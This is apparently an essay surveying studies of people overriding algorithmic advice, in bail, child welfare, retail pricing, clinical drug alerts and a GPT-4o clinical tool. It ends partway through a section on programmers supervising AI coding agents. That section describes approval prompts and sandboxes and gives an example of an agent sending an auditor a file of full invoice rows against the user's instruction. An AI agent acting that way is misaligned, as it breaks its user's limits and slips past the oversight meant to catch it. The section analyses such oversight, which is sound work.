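In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) randomized whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a defendant's risk score. Neither the bail study nor the hotline papers had randomized who saw a score. Court staff calculated the score, called the Public Safety Assessment, for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge could require cash bail or release the defendant on a signed promise to return.

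The early results cover 1,891 cases. The judge accepted a signed promise in 705 of 943 cases without the score and in 705 of 948 with it. New crime was also about equally common in the two groups, at 28% and 27%.

Although these totals are similar, the judge agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often when shown the score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without the score and 24% with it. Seeing the score did not make the decisions measurably more accurate.

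Random assignment let the researchers compare accuracy despite selective labels. Suppose two groups of the same size contain equal but unknown numbers of people who would behave well if released on a promise. If the judge releases 10 more of these people in the group with scores than in the other group, then 10 fewer of them faced unnecessary bail, and the researchers can work this out without knowing how many there were in total.

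Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because doing so would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. In the Wisconsin cases without a displayed score, the algorithm recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. An algorithm that ranks people well can still recommend bail too often if officials set its threshold too low. Angelova and colleagues' bail study, which seems to contradict this estimate, removed the difference in bail rates by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate.

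A wider review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, though they can matter more in close cases. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions in such cases by 30% to 40%. The results are consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge may worry less about being blamed for a release that the algorithm recommended.

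### Whether overrides widen racial gaps

The answer depends partly on whether researchers compare people's decisions with the algorithm's or with what people did before they had it. Fogliato and colleagues made both comparisons for the Allegheny hotline. The table shows the share of calls that led to an investigation. For the last row, they assumed that the tool would select the calls with the highest displayed scores and keep the overall investigation rate the same.

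| | Calls involving Black children | Other calls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Staff using the tool had a smaller racial gap than the tool would have had alone, but the same gap as before it was introduced. They did not seem to follow the score more readily for one race than for the other. The gap was smaller because they also considered other information. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar pattern for poverty, where the tool alone would have investigated poorer neighbourhoods much more often than others. A smaller gap does not prove the decisions were more accurate, since nobody knows what happened to the children in the closed cases.

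The field experiment *Better Together?* (2025) found that showing staff a risk score can also narrow a racial gap that staff have created. In its sample, Black children were nearly twice as likely to be investigated as other children with the same score. When staff could see the score, the gap shrank among low-risk children. The score may have prompted staff to compare a Black child with other low-risk children rather than with a stereotype.

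Results from bail hearings are also mixed. The Wisconsin trial found no substantial effect on racial differences. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk, and judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. But after an unrelated defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and hardly fell for white ones.

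In Kentucky, overrides contributed to a wider gap between Black and white defendants. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research by Albright, which found that judges there were more likely to override a low or moderate risk rating when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from lenient ones. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed both causes, which lay in how judges responded to its scores.

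## Retail managers who change an algorithm's prices and orders

A retailer can carry out its managers' overrides in some stores, ignore them in others and compare the profits, which is an experiment a court cannot run. This avoids the selective labels problem, because the retailer also sees the profits from recommendations that the managers rejected.

### Auto parts that merchants refused to drop

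A chain of American auto-parts shops built a tool that forecasts demand for each part in each store, using local car registrations, the weather and past sales. The chain has to choose its stock carefully because each car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and a customer whose car has broken down will go elsewhere if the part is not on the shelf. The tool flags parts for a store to stop carrying, but the merchants who choose the stock could keep them. They did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*

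Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested whether the merchants' overrides increased profit. For each flagged part, the company followed the merchant's decision in most stores and the tool's in a random 15%, so the researchers could compare the part's profit under both. Over 12 months and more than 30,000 products, they found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

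However, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market. The merchants lost money on average because the great majority of parts were older, with stable or falling sales. The tool had little sales history to learn from for new parts, but the merchants could ask suppliers about them. Dealerships handle most repairs while a car is under warranty and buy parts directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers see early demand that the chain does not. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers discussed this kind of information all the time.

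This is good evidence that private information can justify an override, though the experiment did not measure what each merchant knew. In several robustness checks, the overall loss was significant only at the 10% level, but the difference between new and older parts was much clearer. The trial tested only one kind of override, keeping a part that the tool recommended removing.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, in which merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. Allowing these changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the algorithm alone. New parts can hardly account for the whole gain, since they made up only 521 of the 17,476 products listed in the paper. One possible explanation for the opposite results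 of the two experiments is that a merchant who corrects a forecast supplies a fact and leaves the calculation to the software, whereas a merchant who vetoes a removal also replaces the calculation. But the experiments involved different decisions, so they do not show that this was the cause.

### Blocking price cuts at Zalando

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices unless a manager intervenes. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these interventions affected about 7% of daily prices. Managers could only lower a price, and they applied the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could set a different one for each.

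The researchers ran two experiments in which the company secretly blocked a random selection of the managers' price cuts. The first lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the less promising half of the cuts. The researchers identified these by using the company's forecasts to compare the profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered 650,000 products and included the more promising cuts too. The table shows the effect of blocking on products for which managers had proposed a cut.

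| | Less promising cuts only | All cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% figure is probably so high because the products earned very little at the managers' prices, and some lost money. In the second experiment, blocking the more promising half of the cuts reduced profit, so Zalando could accept some overrides and refuse others. Angelova and colleagues struggled to identify which judges should be allowed to override a risk score, but Zalando's method avoids that problem by ranking individual decisions rather than the people who made them.

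The company's own forecasts could help identify good overrides even though they do not contain the manager's private information. To explain this, Huelden and colleagues point to the limits that Zalando places on its algorithm, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Managers can exceed these limits, so some of their best decisions may have been large price cuts that the forecasts already supported but the algorithm was not allowed to make. If so, relaxing the limits might achieve some of the same benefit.

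Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount, because blocking a price cut leaves more stock in the warehouse, which the company may later have to sell for even less. Three of the four researchers also worked for Zalando.

### Clearance prices at Zara

Zara's managers had the final say over every clearance price. At the end of each season, the Spanish fashion chain sells its remaining stock over about 10 to 12 weeks, and one manager per country decides each week which prices to cut. In the past, managers divided the remaining stock by the current weekly sales to see how long it would last. If it would outlast the sale, they usually cut the price. They also lowered some groups of items to the same price as others. Zara's rules did not let them price those groups separately again, so they had fewer prices to set.

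From 2008 Zara gradually introduced software that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue, even if some clothes go unsold. Suppose a shop has 1,000 shirts and six weeks left. At €15 it sells 100 a week, so the stock would last ten weeks and the old rule calls for a cut. At €10 it would sell 140 a week. Over the six weeks, keeping the price at €15 brings in €9,000 and leaves 400 shirts, while cutting it to €10 brings in €8,400 and leaves 160. A manager who cuts too early cannot undo the mistake, because Zara's prices cannot rise again during a sale.

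Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven sales campaigns at Zara between 2010 and 2013. In the first campaign, adherence to the recommended prices was 61.0% in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in countries where franchisees did. When managers departed from a recommendation, they chose a lower price more often than a higher one. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by 19.9%.

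Managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated, so they had no obvious financial reason to reject the advice. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that the managers were still following the old rule. Managers of Zara's own shops were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the price for each additional week that the stock would last. The software's display may have encouraged this, because it was modelled on the old weekly reports and prominently showed stock and speed of sales.

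Each additional price category made managers of Zara's own shops 2.6 percentage points more likely to override, and when they did, they tended to merge categories as before. Franchise managers became 1.5 percentage points less likely to override with each added category, perhaps because they left the harder problems to the software, but the evidence for this decrease was statistically weaker.

Zara then changed the display twice. In summer 2011 it added a revenue score, which compared the money earned in the sale with the value of the initial stock at regular prices. This made no measurable difference to adherence. A score means little to someone who does not know what a good score is. In summer 2012 Zara placed the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year beside the current one. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 points relative to adherence among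 managers of Zara's own shops.

Adherence changed most among the franchise managers who had followed the software least. It rose by 15.3 points in the lowest quarter and fell by 4.7 points in the highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since unusually low or high figures in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next. Zara also made each change everywhere at once, so the comparison group saw the new display too. Managers in that group had helped improve the software and may have needed the explanation less.

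Higher adherence is useful to Zara only if the recommendations are good. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who overrode the software more often earned less revenue, but managers may also override it more in countries where clothes are selling badly. The 2008 pilot is better evidence. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes it as a controlled experiment in Belgian and Irish shops that raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. However, the pilot tested the new pricing process as a whole, not the right to override it.

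### Why people move part of the way

Many managers who disagree with a forecast adjust it rather than accept or reject it outright. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually improved it.

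Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose an explanation for why adjustments so often miss. They suggest that people average their own estimate with the algorithm's and use much the same weight every time:

final forecast = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

The weight w should depend on whether the person knows something the algorithm does not. If w is constant, people adjust the algorithm's output too much when they have no private information and too little when they do.

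In a made-up example, an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas in each of two shops. The manager's own estimate is 150 for both, and the manager always gives it a weight of 0.4, so the final forecast for each shop is 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 100 = 120. At the first shop, the manager has only a hunch, and the shop sells 100 umbrellas. At the second, the manager knows about an upcoming festival next door that is not in the algorithm's data, and the shop sells 150.

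| | Actual sales | Final forecast | Error | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a hunch | 100 | 120 | 20 too high | 0 |
| Knows about the festival | 150 | 120 | 30 too low | 1 |

A different constant weight would not reduce the total error. At 0.8 the errors would be 40 and 10, and at any weight between 0 and 1 they add up to 50. The manager can reduce the total only by weighting the two shops differently.

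In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. As expected, they tended to give the algorithm's forecast a constant weight when averaging it with their own, which the researchers estimated increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which facts the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even though its calculations remained hidden. With this information, the manager in the example could see that the algorithm took account of the weather but not festivals. In a third experiment, encouraging participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only when they had private information reduced the error by 34%.

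*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that companies ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it did not use, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The manager would then answer "nothing" for the first shop and "50 more" for the second. In simplified mathematical models, this makes predictions more accurate because people's random errors affect them less.

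Other experiments also suggest that people are poor at recognising when to intervene. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 participants recommendations that some of them could adjust. The right to adjust made people somewhat more willing to choose the algorithm, as Dietvorst and colleagues had found. But participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and the decisions became less accurate overall. In a fact-checking task, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information and to a lesser extent because they distrusted the AI.

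### A model that staff could inspect

Knowing which facts an algorithm uses may help people, but an experiment at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, suggests that seeing exactly how it works may not help them more. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied employees called allocators, who decide how many of each product to send to each shop.

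For half the decisions, the allocators received advice from a simple model that took a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays, and the allocators could not follow its reasoning. They accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often when they felt very uncertain about demand. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

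The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 employees. When the simple model recommended something surprising, allocators looked for a reason and invented an explanation of what had gone wrong. For example, an allocator might decide that last week's sales were a fluke and that the average was therefore too high. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting" because the allocators believed they understood the causes of demand better than they did. Allocators couldn't inspect the opaque model's reasoning in this way. They were also more willing to trust it because they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

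The colleagues' involvement makes it hard to tell how much of the difference came from opacity. Acceptance of the simple model might also have been higher if colleagues had helped build it. The allocators also had good reason to question a three-week average, since it did not account for an approaching holiday. The experiment therefore does not contradict the benefit that Balakrishnan and colleagues found in listing an algorithm's inputs. A list can show people whether their information is new, while a formula they can work through also makes it easier to dispute the result.

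### Planning for the override at Alibaba

The Chinese retailer Alibaba tried changing an algorithm's recommendations rather than the behavior of the people who receive them. In its warehouses, an algorithm designed to minimize wasted space specifies which box workers should use for an order and in what sequence they should pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. When workers changed the box, they chose a larger one about three quarters of the time, and packing took about 50% longer, according to slides published by Dinalog, a Dutch logistics institute.

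Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for these overrides. Sometimes workers have information that the algorithm lacks and find a better solution. A worker holding a soft jacket may see that it can be folded to fit a different box. At other times, the instructions are too complicated to follow exactly, or the worker does not want to follow them. A computer may find the only arrangement that fits six awkwardly shaped objects into a small box. A worker who tries it, fails and fetches a larger box has wasted the time spent on the first attempt.

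The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and a new version of the algorithm adjusted its instructions for these packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

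Adherence improved here because the algorithm's recommendations were closer to what workers would have done anyway. A company that judged the software by adherence alone could recommend a large box for every order, which workers would rarely reject but which would waste cardboard and space in delivery vans. Alibaba limited this waste by changing the recommendation only for packages where it expected an override. Workers still chose a larger box for nearly a quarter of those packages.

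## Clinicians who dismiss computer warnings

Prescribing software usually checks a drug order after the doctor enters it. It compares the order with the patient's record and shows a warning if it detects a problem, such as an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination with another drug. Doctors can respond by cancelling or changing the order, but they override most of these warnings and proceed with the original order.

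### How often doctors override drug alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Two later reviews pooled results for alerts about interactions between drugs. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found an override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found a rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

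*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Inpatient orders set off 323 alerts per 100 drugs. Clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts.

The most common reasons for dismissing warnings in Poly and colleagues' review were "will monitor" and the patient's previous tolerance of the drug. Some doctors also said that the medication list was out of date or that they were switching the patient to another drug. These are examples of private information, but "will monitor" is harder to interpret. It may describe a careful plan to order blood tests or just be the quickest option to click.

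### Whether the overrides were right

Pharmacists or doctors usually judge an override by reading the patient's chart and applying criteria agreed on in advance. Poly and colleagues found that the results varied widely, even for the same type of alert.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56% to 96% | 0% to 95% |
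| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2% to 87% | 14% to 57% |
| Drugs risky for patients with kidney problems | 74% to 97% | 27% to 88% |

Much of this variation probably comes from the alerts rather than the doctors. Both ends of the range for kidney alerts come from intensive care units at the same Boston hospital. Reviewers judged 27% of the overrides appropriate in 2009 to 2011 and 87.5% in 2016 and 2017. Between those periods, the hospital replaced its own carefully adjusted software with a commercial system that also issued kidney alerts for supplements such as potassium. Most of the supplement alerts were unimportant, and doctors overrode more alerts than before.

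The later Boston study also looked for harm. Reviewers examined 2,448 overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. They found a definite or possible drug injury after 16.5% of inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7% of appropriate ones. Only four of the 56 injuries were definitely due to the drug, and many of the others were changes in heart rhythm that might have had another cause. One patient, whose heart rhythm was already abnormal on admission, had a cardiac arrest after an override and died a few days later. The reviewers thought the drug might have contributed.

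*Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017), the hospital's earlier study, drew on more than 47,000 overridden alerts. It found that the vast majority of overrides were appropriate and identified seven injuries.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in a group of American primary care practices. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. Many of the others put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to certain drug combinations. Typical clinicians, who override less often, may have done better.

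The reviewers in these studies checked only the alerts that doctors dismissed, so they could not tell how often a false warning led a doctor to give up a suitable drug.

### What alert fatigue means

Researchers often blame alert fatigue for the high override rates, but doctors who carefully reject useless alerts would also have high rates. O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent measure of fatigue in the 44 studies they reviewed. The best evidence of fatigue would be that doctors pay less attention to a useful alert when they receive many useless ones.

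*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two reasons doctors might dismiss computer warnings. A doctor may be overloaded, with too much work and too many alerts to pick out the informative ones, or may have seen the same alert so often that it no longer registers. To address overload, a hospital needs to reduce the total number of alerts or the workload, whereas for repetition it may be enough to stop showing an alert that the doctor has already answered for the same patient.

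False alarms make the problem of repeated warnings worse. If a record lists an allergy to a drug that the patient now takes safely, every new order for that drug can set off the same warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding such alerts can become a habit that leads clinicians to overlook real dangers.

In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Some staff reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A hospital that only asked its staff how tired they were of alerts could therefore conclude that the alerts were working when staff were ignoring them. Programmers who have to approve an AI agent's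 commands one by one can develop similar habits.

### Why dismissing most alerts can be reasonable

Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) studied electronic prescriptions by 2,321 clinicians in Massachusetts. They estimated from an expert panel's judgements that it took 331 alerts to prevent one drug injury. A clinician who dismissed every alert would therefore be right in about 330 of 331 cases. If a clinician needs 20 seconds to consider an alert properly, preventing one injury takes almost two hours.

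A doctor who receives 20 alerts a day and dismisses them all would miss a chance to prevent an injury about once every 17 working days. The doctor might never find out, because the patient may become ill later and see someone else.

Weingart and colleagues estimated that 10% of alerts accounted for 60% of the injuries prevented. The table applies their estimates to 3,310 alerts, enough to prevent ten injuries, and again assumes 20 seconds per alert.

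| | Most useful 10% of alerts | Other 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 331 | 2,979 |
| Injuries they can prevent | 6 | 4 |
| Alerts per injury prevented | 55 | 745 |
| Reading time per injury prevented | 18 minutes | More than 4 hours |

A doctor who acts on only the most useful 10% of alerts prevents six of the ten injuries that the alerts could prevent. A doctor who acts on a random 10% prevents only one on average, although both override 90% of alerts. To do as well as the first doctor, doctors need to know which alerts matter before they spend time on them, so hospitals have tried to remove or rank alerts in advance.

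### Cutting and ranking alerts

A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested software that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. The units switched to it in random order, so researchers could compare units that had switched with those that had not. According to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) also reports that staff monitored patients better when such a combination was unavoidable, and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

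This is good evidence for well-chosen alerts. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from removing the other alerts, because only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial. The remaining four went from having none to having a short, relevant list.

The People's Pharmacy describes a hospital that revised 47% of its interaction alerts, partly by linking them to patients' laboratory results. Alerts and overrides each fell by 40%, which suggests that doctors dismissed about the same share as before. The change saved them time but apparently did not make them more receptive to the remaining alerts. The hospital recorded two safety events during the study, but no comparable count from before the change is available.

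The 2024 review that found a 90% override rate also reported that rates stayed high after hospitals removed many alerts. Removing alerts puts some patients at risk, since the less useful 90% of alerts in the example above still prevented four injuries out of ten.

Few studies have measured the effect on patients. Only five of the 44 that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* calls the effect of interaction alerts on patients unproven.

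### A language model that checks clinicians in Nairobi

Conventional drug alerts follow fixed rules, but a language model can read a clinician's notes and comment on the whole visit, including the questions asked, the tests ordered and the diagnosis. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses one such tool, AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship.

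The first version of Penda's tool gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version introduced in January 2025 checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes an important field. A green tick appears if it detects no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician does not have to follow the advice.

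*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this version in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows how much less common errors were among clinicians with the tool, first during a month of getting used to it and then during the seven-week main study.

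| Type of error | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Patient history and examination | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer (not significant) | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer (not significant) | 13% fewer |

Errors remained common even with the tool. The study's figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with it, compared with about 57% without it.

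### Getting clinicians to answer the red warnings

During the first month, Penda found that clinicians were ignoring many of the red warnings. It counted the visits that ended with a warning still red. It also ran the tool invisibly for clinicians without access, to count how many of their visits would have ended the same way. At first the figure was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made almost no difference.

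Part of the problem was timing. The tool had slowed down because so many clinicians were using it at once, and Penda's engineers had to rework it to respond in under three seconds on average. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda had learned in earlier tests that clinicians found it awkward to change a plan they had already explained to the patient, so it coached them to write their notes during the visit. It also adjusted the tool's thresholds so that it would not recommend tests the clinics could not perform.

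Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how they used the tool. Managers told clinicians how often they left warnings red and how they ranked among their peers. Zara had similarly raised adherence among its franchise managers by giving them a benchmark for their results.

By the end of the study, about 20% of visits by clinicians with the tool ended with a red warning, compared with 40% for clinicians without it. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings. The share of their visits in which the first check of at least one part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35%. But coaching did not reach everyone, and the clinicians who left the most warnings red got worse again towards the end. Because Penda made several changes close together while clinicians were also gaining experience, the study cannot show which change helped most.

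Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits with a final red warning about the diagnosis and in 21% of visits with a green tick. Clinicians may therefore have been right to reject many of the red warnings.

The tool's warnings and the physicians' ratings were both based on written notes, so a clinician could clear a warning and receive a better rating by writing fuller notes, without asking different questions or changing treatment. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

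### Whether patients did better

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a larger test of patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

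The failure rate was 2.2% in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and only 90 saw one with it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. These results make a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

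Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public reports that a clinical officer named Njeri said the tool helped her notice signs of an infant's heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and considered the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought only 284 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions were justified.

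The panel considered the advice unsafe or inappropriate in only 42 cases, so clinicians wrongly accepted bad advice in at most 42 of the 716 unjustified decisions. In most of the others, they probably followed good advice only partly or not at all. The review did not cover green ticks, so it could not show whether a tick had falsely reassured anyone.

Penda's earlier coaching may explain part of the difference between the studies, because the 2026 trial added no incentives to use the tool. Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4o, but most of GPT-4o's red warnings were already sound. A better model would therefore help less than expected if clinicians still did not act on its warnings. If they did act, and treatment prevented the problem, the warning could later look like a false alarm, which makes it harder to train prediction models on patient records.

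### Liability for rejecting a correct warning

A doctor who overrides a warning usually leaves a record of having seen it, which a patient's lawyer could use in court. Researchers have tested how this might affect jurors by describing malpractice cases to members of the public. In an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either brain bleeding or a chest abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had detected the problem. Telling them how often the AI made mistakes reduced this effect.

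Jurors were also influenced by whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a later experiment described by Penn State, 282 people read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding on a brain scan that AI had flagged as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist reached the same conclusion in both versions, but 74.7% of participants found a breach of duty in the first and 52.9% in the second. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* puts the figure at 56.3% for a radiologist working without AI.

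Reading every scan twice takes more time, and the experiment tested only how jurors viewed the practice, not whether it helps radiologists find more bleeding. The mock jurors also read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Still, the results suggest that a doctor who worries about being sued has a reason to follow an AI warning even when it is probably wrong. This could lead to extra scans and treatment for patients who do not need them. If courts or hospitals also considered the system's false alarm rate, as some of the mock jurors did, doctors would have less reason to follow such warnings.

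## Programmers approving and interrupting AI coding agents

An AI coding agent proposes actions and the programmer decides whether to object, whereas a drug alert appears after a doctor has decided what to prescribe. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug in a website, in ordinary language. The agent, which runs on a language model, then reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, gets stuck or needs an answer.

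### What a permission prompt shows

A programmer can usually undo a bad edit by going back to a saved version. But an agent's command can delete a database or send private data to another company, and the finished code may show no trace of either. Many agents therefore ask for approval before such actions. Anthropic's Claude Code asked by default before running a command or changing a file until August 2026, when the company began to change that default. When it asks, the programmer sees the proposed command and approves or rejects it. OpenAI's Codex works inside a restricted environment called a sandbox, and OpenAI has it request approval only to go beyond the sandbox's limits. The programmer can approve an action once or allow that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

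A command can be hard to judge from the approval prompt alone. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) gives the example of "python script.py", which may be safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the prompt doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

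Programmers can also switch the prompts off, which turns approval before action into supervision with a veto.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

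According to Anthropic, someone who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, because they can reject a bad step before it happens. Experienced users instead let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with automation from the start. The interruption rate leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, as does a count of disengagements in test cars.

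The table lists the most common reasons for stopping, from samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. Claude, the model that runs the agent, sorted the reasons into categories.

| Why people interrupted the agent | Why the agent stopped itself |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections: 32% | To offer a choice between approaches: 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much: 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results: 21% |
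| They had enough help to continue alone: 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request: 13% |
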